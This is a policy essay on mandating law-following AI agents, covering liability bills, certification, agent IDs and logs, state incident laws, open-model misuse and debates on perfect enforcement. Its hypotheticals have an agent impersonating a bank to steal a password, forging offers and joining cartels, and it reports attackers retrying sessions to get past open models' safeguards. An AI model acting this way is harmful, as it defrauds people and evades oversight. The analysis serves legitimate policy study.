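The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, says that the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about a product, and unreasonably dangerous products. A section against unconscionable limits on liability addresses the complaint about one-sided contracts. Companies that deploy a system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorisation. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to drop it from a case if the developer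 was available and solvent. The deployer would stay in the case if the developer could not pay, which addresses the judgment-proof problem and gives the deployer a reason to check the developer's finances.

The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act concerns unintended actions, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would therefore plainly cover the break-in, which nobody ordered, but perhaps not a cartel that a manager asked the agent to join. The manager's company would be liable for the cartel under ordinary law. The draft's sponsors also want civil penalties for companies that break its safety rules, according to an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

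Two proposals from autumn 2026 focus on agents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability can deter the managers of a firm with no assets, since they can still go to prison.

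Other drafts would combine liability with limits on state power. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, but would override state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and also override state laws. Either draft could leave victims worse off in a state whose own rules were stricter.

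### Should certified agents get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is legal protection for those who meet a stated standard. Here, it would wholly or partly protect a company from lawsuits if the company used a certified law-following agent and the agent broke the law anyway. This would reward companies for certification, and small developers would know in advance what they had to do.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 proposed a trade of this kind for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would get some protection from lawsuits in return for disclosing how they trained and evaluated their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity and said that the professionals would remain responsible for their advice, PYMNTS reports. Leaving responsibility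 with the professional makes sense when a doctor checks the software's suggestion before treating a patient. An autonomous agent may have nobody reviewing its decisions, which would leave its victims with nobody but the developer to sue.

Full immunity for certified agents would be a mistake. Certificates are weak evidence of how an agent will behave once deployed, and a developer with immunity would have little reason to fix problems the tests missed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal regulation, argues that liability for severe harm, "with no blanket safe harbor", would give a developer's other duties real consequences. It adds that the blueprint does not turn this principle into a workable standard.

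A partial safe harbour could protect certified companies from punitive damages but not from paying compensation. In the earlier example, a rich developer without a certificate would expect to pay $5 million (10% of $50 million). With a certificate it would expect to pay at most $0.5 million, so it would willingly spend $1 million on certification. The grower could still recover its full $5 million loss if it won. But once certified, the developer would bear only a tenth of any remaining harm, so the tests would have to be demanding and the regulator would have to update them.

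The protection should also end if the company changes the agent, uses it for tasks outside the certificate, hides test results, or keeps using it after learning that it breaks the law. Without these conditions, a company could certify a law-following agent and then retrain it to obey illegal orders.

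## How would a mandate be enforced, including against unregistered agents?

A regulator could enforce a law-following mandate by punishing the companies behind an agent that breaks the law. It could also get banks, phone companies and cloud providers to turn uncertified agents away. Punishment works only if someone can trace the agent to its owner. Refusing service can hinder even untraceable agents, but it also burdens law-abiding people who use the same services.

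### From a phone call to a fine

Suppose the mandate covers purchasing, and the chocolate maker has told its agent to find out the lowest price a grower would accept. The agent starts a second agent, which phones the grower's bookkeeper, claims to be from her bank and talks her into revealing a password. A week later she discovers the bank never called and complains to the phone company and the police.

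*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in which AI agents present an ID when they use the phone service. The phone company's records therefore show which deployer runs the calling agent, and that agent's ID links to the ID of the agent that created it. The police go to the deployer, with a warrant if they need one, and use its logs to identify the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might have traced the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs may only save time.

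Here the deployer is the software firm that built the purchasing agent on an AI company's model. The firm's logs can also help explain why the call happened. If a manager at the chocolate maker told the agent to get the password, most of the blame belongs there. If the manager asked only for a good price, the regulator would look at the software firm and the AI company, and could run the saved task many times on both the original model and the firm's modified version. If only the modified version made the call, the firm's changes probably caused it.

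Enforcement requires logs of what agents did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper by Chan and others, describes cloud companies that offered business customers language models with no logging. Google's version kept records for 72 hours, so they would have been gone by the time the bookkeeper complained a week later. A mandate would therefore need to set a minimum period for keeping logs. It might require full records for an agent that runs a prison, but only records of payments and outside communications for a purchasing agent.

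The sanction should depend on the cause. The regulator could order the software firm to correct the agent and pass a new test, and fine the firm if it had been careless. Until then, the regulator could suspend only the agent's phone calls, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. If the flaw was in the underlying model, every deployer's agents would share it, and the regulator could order a recall, in which the AI company would withdraw that version and go back to an older certified one. An agent blocked by one phone company could move to another, but if both companies reported the same ID, the deployer could shut the agent down everywhere.

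Some violations never lead to a complaint because the victims don't know about them, as is usual with cartels. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests watching groups of agents for signs such as prices that move together, since each agent's behaviour may look harmless by itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents also report one another. For example, a law-following agent that received an offer to fix hazelnut prices could forward the offer to the competition authority. The authority would need a way to filter these reports, because agents can write convincing false ones, perhaps about a rival.

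### Who answers for which failure

The AI company is best placed to train and test the model, fix known weaknesses and warn deployers about them. The software firm controls what the agent can reach, so it should limit the agent's tools, keep the logs, report incidents and be able to stop the agent. The chocolate maker cannot inspect a model, but it can avoid giving illegal orders and answer honestly when the agent asks whether something is allowed.

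Lawfare's workshop record notes that an agent may behave much worse than its principal, for instance by using criminal means to carry out an innocent request. Holding the principal fully responsible would then be unjust. This is a good reason not to fine a chocolate maker that used a certified agent in good faith, though it may still owe the grower damages.

Now suppose the software firm had retrained the model to be more persuasive on the phone, which removed its tendency to refuse fraud. The firm should then take on the developer's duties for the new version, including certification. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the original provider's obligations. Under the ID scheme in Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper, a retrained model would get a new system identifier linked to the old one, so a bank could see that the original certificate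 no longer applied.

The AI company should still be responsible for its own part. If it sold the software firm a switch to turn off the safeguards, or kept supplying the firm after learning about the fraud, the regulator could punish both. If the software firm hid the change, it should bear the penalty alone.

### Reports and fines in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already provide part of this system for the most advanced models by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's final text adopted much of California's, including the definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The deadlines and fines differ, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

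| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |

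California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law may change more over time because its new office can write further rules.

Neither law would help the bookkeeper much. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A stolen password would not normally qualify. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, which may make companies more candid but prevents a bank from checking an agent's history.

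The fines are small for the companies involved. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. An early version of California's bill had a maximum of $10 million, and New York's governor also negotiated the penalties down. A fine this size might persuade a company to file a report on time, but not to withdraw a profitable agent. A law-following mandate would need larger fines or the power to suspend agents.

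The federal government has tried to override such state laws, so far without success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. The order put some federal funding at risk and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute.

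Some proposals in Congress would override state AI laws and others would leave stronger state laws in place, but none had passed by early December 2026.

A state that wants a law-following mandate would be safest from federal override if it started with the AI agents it buys and uses itself. Trump's order asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt rules on states' own purchase and use of AI. New York has also prepared for a federal reporting system. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from the insurance publisher IRMI, describes when the state can accept another reporting rule in place of its own, even if the reports do not go to New York.

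### What an ID would contain

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for individual instances of AI agents, where an instance is roughly one user's session with an agent. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and linked information, such as a description of the system, its past incidents, its certificates and any agents it has created. Registration would connect the ID to a person or company that can be held responsible for the agent.

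The identifier has to work outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one provider's system, from global ones that anyone on the internet can use. A bank that received a global identifier could ask the agent's home provider to confirm that the agent exists.

The user's name does not have to be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only some people can look up the owner. The infrastructure paper similarly proposes that a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity and reveal it only for good reason, such as a criminal investigation. The intermediary would be a target for hackers and for governments that want to watch people.

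A criminal could also copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. Digital signatures can make this much harder by tying an ID to one agent's messages. Without them, the police might accuse an innocent company of making the call to the bookkeeper. Chan and colleagues warn that an ID should never be the only evidence against someone.

Even a genuine certificate may be unreliable. A company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. The infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues cites research that found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because the worst sites had the most to gain from a seal. Owners of AI henchmen would have the same reason to look for a careless certifier, so the regulator would need to check the certifiers too.

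### Turning uncertified agents away

A bank could refuse large payments from an agent without an ID, and a phone company could refuse to give it a line. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that were not verifiably law-following. They also suggest chips that would not run uncertified agents, much as Apple controls which apps an iPhone will install. Congress could require the government to run its own agents only on such chips.

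These gatekeepers vary in what they can detect. Banks already have to identify their customers. Cloud providers can notice someone running thousands of agents in their data centres, but not one agent running on a laptop. Websites can detect the least, because an agent can use an ordinary browser as a person would, and the puzzles they use to tell people from software are unreliable.

Refusing service to unregistered agents would also put ordinary users' privacy at risk. If an agent used the same ID at a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political forum, anyone who combined their records could track its user, much as advertisers do with cookies. A handful of companies provide most cloud computing, so asking them to inspect their customers' agents would give them information about a large part of society.

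Competition could suffer too. A large AI company might design an ID system that did not recognise its rivals' agents. Users might have to switch to a certified deployer even if its agents worked badly in their language. A flawed standard could be hard to replace once everyone relied on it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it offline worldwide, because the system that routes internet traffic accepted the provider's routing information without verifying it. Network operators have been slow to adopt a safer version.

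Chan and others point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a way to keep small developers in the market. This model would work for IDs but not for law-following certificates. Let's Encrypt only has to check that someone controls a web address, while an auditor might have to run thousands of tests on an agent. Public money for audits of small developers' agents would help more.

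Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs and would still let agents without them use most services. For example, a bank could let an unidentified agent make small payments but not large ones. This is the right approach for ordinary commerce. A mandate could require IDs for large transfers, mass phone calls and access to government systems, where an agent can do great harm, but not for other activity on the web.

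### Denying legal effect

As another sanction, the Fordham article proposes canceling the legal effect of some of a henchman's actions. If a henchman induced a person to sign a disadvantageous contract, that person could withdraw from it. Courts could set aside a henchman's government orders as unlawful, as they already do with arbitrary decisions by federal agencies.

Suppose the chocolate maker's agent shows a grower a forged offer from a competitor. The grower believes it and sells ten tonnes of hazelnuts for $6,000 a tonne when the market price is $8,000. Ordinary contract law would already let the grower cancel the sale, because the agent lied about something important. The new rule would matter if the grower could prove that the agent was a henchman but not that the offer was forged.

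Suppose the chocolate maker has resold the nuts to a baker who knew nothing about this. If the grower's contract with the chocolate maker were void from the start, the baker might lose the nuts. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this by making the contract "voidable", meaning that it stands until the grower cancels it. Under American sales law, a buyer who pays for goods in good faith can generally keep them even if the seller got them through a voidable contract. The baker would keep the nuts, and the grower would claim the missing $20,000 from the chocolate maker.

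The rule could also tempt people to escape fair bargains. If a grower sold at the market price and the price then doubled, the grower might search the agent's record for an excuse to cancel. Allowing cancellation only of disadvantageous contracts helps, provided courts judge the disadvantage as of the day of the sale. The infrastructure paper warns that merchants cannot plan if buyers can easily reverse their agents' orders, and that users may supervise their agents less if mistakes have no consequences for them. The Fordham rule largely avoids both problems, because only the other party can cancel, not the agent's user.

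Cancelling government decisions needs a similar limit. If a henchman in a benefits office wrongly stopped a thousand disability payments, a court could restore them all without making each claimant prove what went wrong. But the same agent would also have approved valid claims, and cancelling those would hurt people who did nothing wrong. Courts should therefore set aside the decisions that harmed people and let the others stand until a human has reviewed them.

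Denial of legal effect can also work against foreign companies. A company abroad may ignore a fine, but if it wants a local court to enforce its contract, it has to accept that court's rules. The sanction doesn't affect thieves, because they don't need valid contracts.

### Open models, foreign agents and criminals

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. There may be no deployer that keeps logs, and the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

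Attackers are already using such models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It said attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). These resellers sell access to models that companies run on their own servers.

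Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the company is tracking dozens of hacking groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, CyberScoop reports. Many use older open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes.

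A mandate would have little effect on these attackers. They already risk prison for hacking, so an extra penalty for using an unregistered agent would hardly deter them. Many work from countries that will not extradite them. Before developers publish an open model, a government could require them to test how easily someone can remove its safeguards, but that would not affect models already in circulation or developers abroad who ignore the rule. Banning open models would take a useful tool away from researchers and small companies, while criminals would keep their copies.

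The illegal resellers are easier to deal with, because the companies that run the models can cut off their accounts. A mandate could require these companies to verify large customers and look for signs of resale. It could also treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones when they sell to local customers. A local company that rented an agent willing to break the law from an overseas website would still have an office, a bank account and managers in the regulator's jurisdiction.

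Supporters of a mandate can reply that it does not have to reach every agent, as long as the most capable ones comply. *Visibility into AI Agents* observed in 2024 that people could use the most capable models only through the companies that ran them. The best open models are now only months behind, but that gap still matters where agents compete. A law-abiding company could defend its network with a better agent than its attackers had. A government or large business that wanted the best agent would have to get it from a supplier that the regulator could inspect.

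This reply works best for the dangers O'Keefe and colleagues care most about. A prison system or an army buys its agents openly and in large numbers, and a court or legislature can demand to see the certificates. The reply is weaker for hacking and fraud, because a criminal does not need the best agent if an old one can hack into a hospital's computers in an hour and a half.

Other defences matter more against those crimes. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that the hacking tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The grower could have required a second proof of identity at login. The bookkeeper's password would then have been useless by itself, whoever ran the agent that called her.

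## What is lost if AI agents never break the law?

If AI agents never broke the law, people would lose some harmless shortcuts, some leniency from officials, and one of the ways they get bad laws changed. The loss would be small while people could easily do things without an agent, but it would grow as they depended more on agents for ordinary tasks. Legal scholars study this problem as "perfect enforcement", in which technology prevents or detects every violation, so nobody, or almost nobody, breaks the rule. Much of their work is older than AI agents and deals with cars, cameras and copyright.

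### Why so much speeding goes unpunished

Speeding is the usual example because so many people do it. In a survey published by the US Department of Transportation in 1998, 65% of drivers admitted to speeding occasionally, 18% to 25% to doing it a few days a week, and 7% to 10% to doing it every day. Cheng suspects in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006) that these figures are too low for highways. He cites a researcher studying police stops of Black drivers on the New Jersey Turnpike, who found in July 1993 that at most 5.8% of drivers were keeping to the limit. More recently, Van Doren wrote in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* that anyone who obeyed the 55 mph limit on one Maryland highway would risk being hit from behind.

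One reason to tolerate speeding is that a speed limit is a crude rule. Rich (2013) points out in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* that a city may set a limit because most accidents involve faster cars, even though some people could safely exceed it. Several state transport departments advise setting a limit at the speed that 85% of drivers already stay below, so about 15% would have to slow down to obey a new limit. Other offences are too trivial to be worth a police officer's time. Rich's examples include dyeing rabbits and failing to return library books.

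Weak enforcement can also be a political compromise. Cheng suggests that insurers get the speed limits they want, while carmakers can keep selling fast cars. Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy".

Many drivers feel entitled to a fair chance of getting away with speeding, and courts and legislatures have partly agreed. When Cheng wrote, only Virginia and the District of Columbia had statutes against radar detectors, whose main purpose is to help drivers avoid speeding tickets. In 1977 New York's highest court held that a driver who warned others of a speed trap by radio had committed no offence. But twenty years later it upheld the conviction of a man who had cycled past a suspected drug den, shouting that the police were watching.

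Legislators also set many penalties on the assumption that the police would catch few offenders. If the fine for speeding is $150 and the police catch one speeding trip in 1,000, speeding costs a driver an average of 15 cents a trip. If a camera caught every trip, a commuter who sped to and from work 250 days a year would owe $75,000.

Legislatures would probably not need such high fines if every violation were detected. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third, but a higher fine had only a limited additional effect.

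### Turning a speed limit into code

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment on what happens when programmers have to enforce a speed limit exactly as written. According to a post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, they recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who worked alone. Each wrote a program that compared the car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, another had instructions to enforce its intent, and a third received a detailed specification that had been through legal review.

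The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), reports that a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets on the trip. On a normal day the route had at most two police cars, and often none.

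Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that the programmers had to decide whether to count each reading over the speed limit as a separate offence or a continuous run of readings as a single one. If a sensor takes one reading a second, ten minutes of speeding could be 600 offences or one. The statute did not settle the question because a police officer with a radar gun normally takes one reading and writes one ticket.

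A law-following car would have an easier task, since it would only have to stay below the limit, without counting offences. But its developer would still have to decide, for example, whether the car may briefly exceed the limit to pass a lorry. In the experiment, people with no legal training made such choices, and nobody outside the project would have known about them if the researchers had not published the results.

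### Is tolerated lawbreaking worth keeping?

Hartzog and colleagues think some inefficiency in law enforcement is worth keeping. Legislators wrote many laws expecting that enforcement would be expensive and that officials would use their judgment, so a machine that applied those laws every time would be harsher than the legislators intended. They propose that whoever automates one stage of law enforcement should keep or add human involvement at another. For example, a city with red-light cameras could have an officer review each violation before sending a ticket, even though this would be slower.

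Cheng takes nearly the opposite view. When almost every driver is speeding, the police can stop anyone they like, and they may choose by race. People who obey the law are worse off than those who don't, and everyone learns that breaking it is fine if nobody catches you. He prefers what he calls structural laws, which make violations difficult or unprofitable. A locked steel mailbox protects letters better than a harsh penalty for stealing them from an open basket. Americans pay tax far more reliably on wages, from which employers withhold it, than on income that nobody else reports to the government.

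Cheng recognises that structural laws take away a person's freedom to break the law and accept the punishment. He replies that selective enforcement also restricts freedom, and does so unequally. This reply is strong for speeding, because drivers benefit from tolerance but the police decide which of them benefit more.

Rich examines the most extreme structural laws, which he calls "impossibility structures". These are government mandates that make a crime practically impossible for everyone, such as a device in every new car that stops drunk people from driving. He says they have real benefits, since there are no victims, nobody goes to prison, and officers have no chance to pick suspects unfairly. But such a device can also stop people from committing a crime for a good reason and from noticing that a law is unjust.

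Rich concludes that perfect prevention is acceptable for offences that require no guilty mind, according to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*. For most other offences, he thinks it endangers people's freedom to think about crime without committing it. This worry applies less to AI agents than to drugs that suppress criminal urges, another of his examples, because someone whose agent refuses to commit fraud can still think about fraud and change their mind.

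### How disobedience changes the law

The best argument for leaving room for lawbreaking is that some laws should not exist. In 1958 Mildred and Richard Loving married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where interracial marriage was a crime. They appealed their convictions, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the law. Rich adds the cases of Gregory Lee Johnson, who burned an American flag, and of John Lawrence and Tyron Garner, whom Texas convicted for having gay sex. If technology had stopped these people from breaking the law, they would have had no convictions to challenge.

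People can sometimes challenge a law without breaking it first, but American courts usually require a real threat of prosecution. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, partly because the state almost never enforced it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor then openly ran a birth control clinic, the state prosecuted them, and in 1965 the Court struck down the ban. Lax enforcement had helped keep a bad law in place for decades, so the case supports the value of open disobedience much more than the value of quiet tolerance.

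*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) argues that perfect enforcement through technology would hinder the development of legal systems. Stanford CIS (2010), a research centre on internet law, gives the example of Rosa Parks, who would never have got to the front of the bus under such enforcement. But it also asks whether a society that could prevent all murders would decline to do so. It would not, and no legal reform has depended on people being free to commit murder. The value of being able to disobey depends on the law, and people often disagree about which laws are bad until long after someone has broken them.

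### Declining, reporting and preventing

An AI agent could decline to break the law, report violations, or prevent them, and these responses have very different consequences for the person it serves. *Ideal enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024), which uses traffic law to explore better forms of enforcement, contains an example of each. An automated car that keeps to the speed limit declines to commit a violation. If it also filmed other cars and sent the evidence to the police, it would be reporting violations. A speed governor, which Ontario requires on trucks, prevents violations by capping the vehicle's speed.

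The mandate that O'Keefe and colleagues propose requires agents to refuse illegal tasks, but a person whose agent refuses can still act alone or ask someone else. A law-following AI travel agent would have had to refuse to book the Lovings' trip if it knew their plans, because Virginia also made it a crime to leave the state for an interracial marriage and then return. The refusal would have been insulting, but the couple could still have driven to Washington.

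Agents that reported violations would change much more than agents that only declined to take part in them. Reporting would bring back the problem of the $75,000 in speeding fines, which declining avoids because the violation never happens. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) warns that sudden increases in the detection of crime can harm society even when the searches reveal nothing about innocent people. People would also stop confiding in their agents. A worker might not ask an agent whether an old cash payment was taxable, because asking would risk an investigation.

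Preventing people from breaking a law takes away their choice whether to obey it. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, distinguishes perfect prevention from perfect surveillance and perfect correction. According to Rich, she also argues that people should not confuse objections to a law with objections to the technology that enforces it. If a ban is unjust, the remedy is to repeal it, and the same technology might be welcome for enforcing a better law. Rich thinks the two objections are harder to separate, because voters may have accepted a law only because they expected patchy enforcement, and a legislature that makes violations impossible changes what they agreed to.

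Rich's point applies to some extent even to an agent that only declines to break the law. People who vote for a 55 mph limit on an empty highway don't expect every driver to obey it. The point is weaker for laws against fraud or bribery, which few people want the state to enforce only occasionally.

An AI agent that always followed the law could not grant leniency that the law forbids. If a statute gave people 30 days to claim a benefit, with no exceptions, a sympathetic clerk might backdate the form of someone who applied on day 31 after leaving hospital. The agent would have to reject the claim. It would not have to enforce every law to the full, though. Police officers and prosecutors may lawfully let many offences go, so an agent that worked for them could give a warning or refer a hard case to a person.

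Officials sometimes disobey the law for bad reasons as well as good ones. In 2004 the mayor of San Francisco had city officials marry about 4,000 same-sex couples in defiance of state law. California's highest court voided the marriages that year, but a legal challenge that grew out of the episode succeeded in 2008. In 2015 Kim Davis, a clerk in Kentucky, illegally refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Giving officials room to disobey the law means accepting both kinds of disobedience, whereas a law-following agent would have refused the mayor's request and issued the licences that Davis withheld.

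### When a refusal leaves no alternative

Suppose some tenants plan to protest against evictions by occupying the lobby of a town hall, which is trespass. They ask their AI agent to order banners, book a coach and invite supporters, and it refuses because this would help them trespass. In 2026 they could do all this themselves in an evening. But if print shops and coach companies one day took orders only from agents, and those agents also refused, the tenants would struggle to hold the protest at all, even though each agent had only declined to help.

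Human refusals rarely have this effect because people differ. Suppose each of 100 printers has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to print the banners. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If all 100 shops used copies of the same AI model, and every copy gave the same answer, the chance would be only 5%. Real agents would vary more, since they would run on different models and have different instructions. But a mandate would make them more alike, at least in how they respond to clearly illegal requests.

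People may also come to depend on agents even if no law requires them to use one. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* points out that some insurers already offer discounts for using autonomous driving technology, and predicts that similar incentives will spread other devices that keep people within the law. A driver who accepts the discount can still take the wheel in an emergency, but a passenger in a car with no steering wheel can only ask the software to go faster.

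The principle that Hartzog and colleagues propose suggests a remedy. If agents must always decline to break the law, governments could make sure people can do things without them. They could keep a staffed counter at the benefits office and require essential businesses to accept orders directly from customers. This would cost money, and the tenants would still have to do by hand what their landlord's agents did in seconds. But the protest would still be possible, and people whose agents refused by mistake could use the same alternatives.

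### Could a narrower or more flexible mandate avoid the loss?

The simplest reply is to limit the mandate to serious offences, as O'Keefe and colleagues largely intend. This would avoid most everyday losses, including those from forbidding ordinary speeding. But the severity of a punishment is a poor guide to whether a law is just. The illustrative clause discussed earlier covers any offence that carries a prison sentence. It would have covered the Virginia law under which the Lovings faced up to five years in prison, and the Texas law under which Johnson was sentenced to a year for burning the flag. It would not have covered Texas's law against gay sex, which carried only a fine.

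A legislature could instead list particular offences, such as murder, fraud and bribery. This would be safer, because few reform movements need an agent to commit any of them. However, the majority that passes an unjust law could also add violations of that law to the list.

Another reply is to let agents rely on the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks a law to avoid a greater harm. Rich's examples are a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a forbidden port in a storm. A well-drafted mandate should allow this defence, since the law does.

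The agent still has to find out whether the emergency is real. If a car believed every passenger who claimed to be bleeding, people running late would soon make the same claim, and Rich warns that any exception invites this kind of abuse. But somebody might die while the car waited for proof. The car could believe the passenger at first, drive only as fast as it safely could, and connect the passenger to an emergency operator, who could send an ambulance or cancel the exception. A fine for false claims would discourage most liars. None of this would help the tenants, because American courts rarely accept necessity as a defence for political protest.

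Supporters of a mandate can also argue that strict obedience would expose bad laws and lead to their repeal. This happened in the 1970s, when US regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that kept them from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers were furious, and Congress prohibited the requirement. If every automated car kept to 55 mph on an empty highway, voters might well demand a higher limit.

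A law is less likely to be repealed when it hurts only a few people or when those people don't know that it is stopping them. Rich fears that a person may never notice the government has removed an option. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* considers an imaginary device that reports the culprit of virtually every crime, and doubts that even such a device would improve the law. A mandate could make the harm easier to see by requiring agents to name the law behind each refusal and developers to publish how often agents cited each law. But the people affected would still have to wait for a legislature to act, and couples like the Lovings would have waited a long time, because most white Americans in 1958 disapproved of interracial marriage.

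The most flexible reply is to let agents follow established enforcement practice. If the limit is 55 mph and the police never stop anyone driving below 65, an automated car could drive at 60 like the cars around it. Thomas (2024) offers some moral support for this idea, arguing that the state has a duty not to fully enforce its own laws, though other considerations can outweigh that duty.

Enforcement practice is hard for an agent to learn. Cheng notes that the police keep no record of exactly which violations they overlook. They may also enforce the law differently in rich and poor neighbourhoods, and an agent that learned from records of past stops could copy the difference. The danger is greater for government agents, because an official who controlled enforcement could free those agents from a law by announcing that nobody would be punished for breaking it.

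Somebody would also have to choose which practices count. If developers chose, a few companies would decide how much speeding a whole country tolerates, and they would have commercial reasons to be generous to their customers. If developers and regulators decided together, the public might never hear of it. Susan Morse (2019), who studies software that automates compliance with tax, banking and other rules, predicts that governments and the makers of such software may settle the content of the law between them. This would be efficient, but drivers and pedestrians would have no part in the discussion.

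A legislature could openly decide how much leeway to give AI agents, for example by allowing automated cars to exceed the posted speed limit by 5 mph. Elected representatives would then make the choice, and anyone could look up the rule. But a car going 60 mph in a 55 mph zone would no longer be breaking the law. Its real limit would be 60, and someone would still have to decide whether it may ever go faster.

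## What does China require of generative AI, and how does it work?

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the mainland public to keep its output within the law and the state's official political values. Many must test their models for compliance and file the results before launch. The rules appear to affect how Chinese models answer political questions, but they put far fewer limits on what an AI agent does for its principal.

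### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main rules are in China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. In the China Law Translate version, Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses these services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also bans content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", along with separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything that harms the nation's image.

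Other parts of Article 4 would look familiar in Europe or America. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination, must respect copyright and privacy, and must not use algorithms or data to create monopolies.

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank could give its own staff a chatbot without following the measures. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it.

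The provider has the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content, even though a user wrote the prompt. If it finds illegal output, it must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and tell the authorities. If users use the service for illegal activities, the provider must act against them, for example by suspending them, keep records, and report to the authorities. In this respect, China requires more than the mandate that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, which only requires an agent to refuse.

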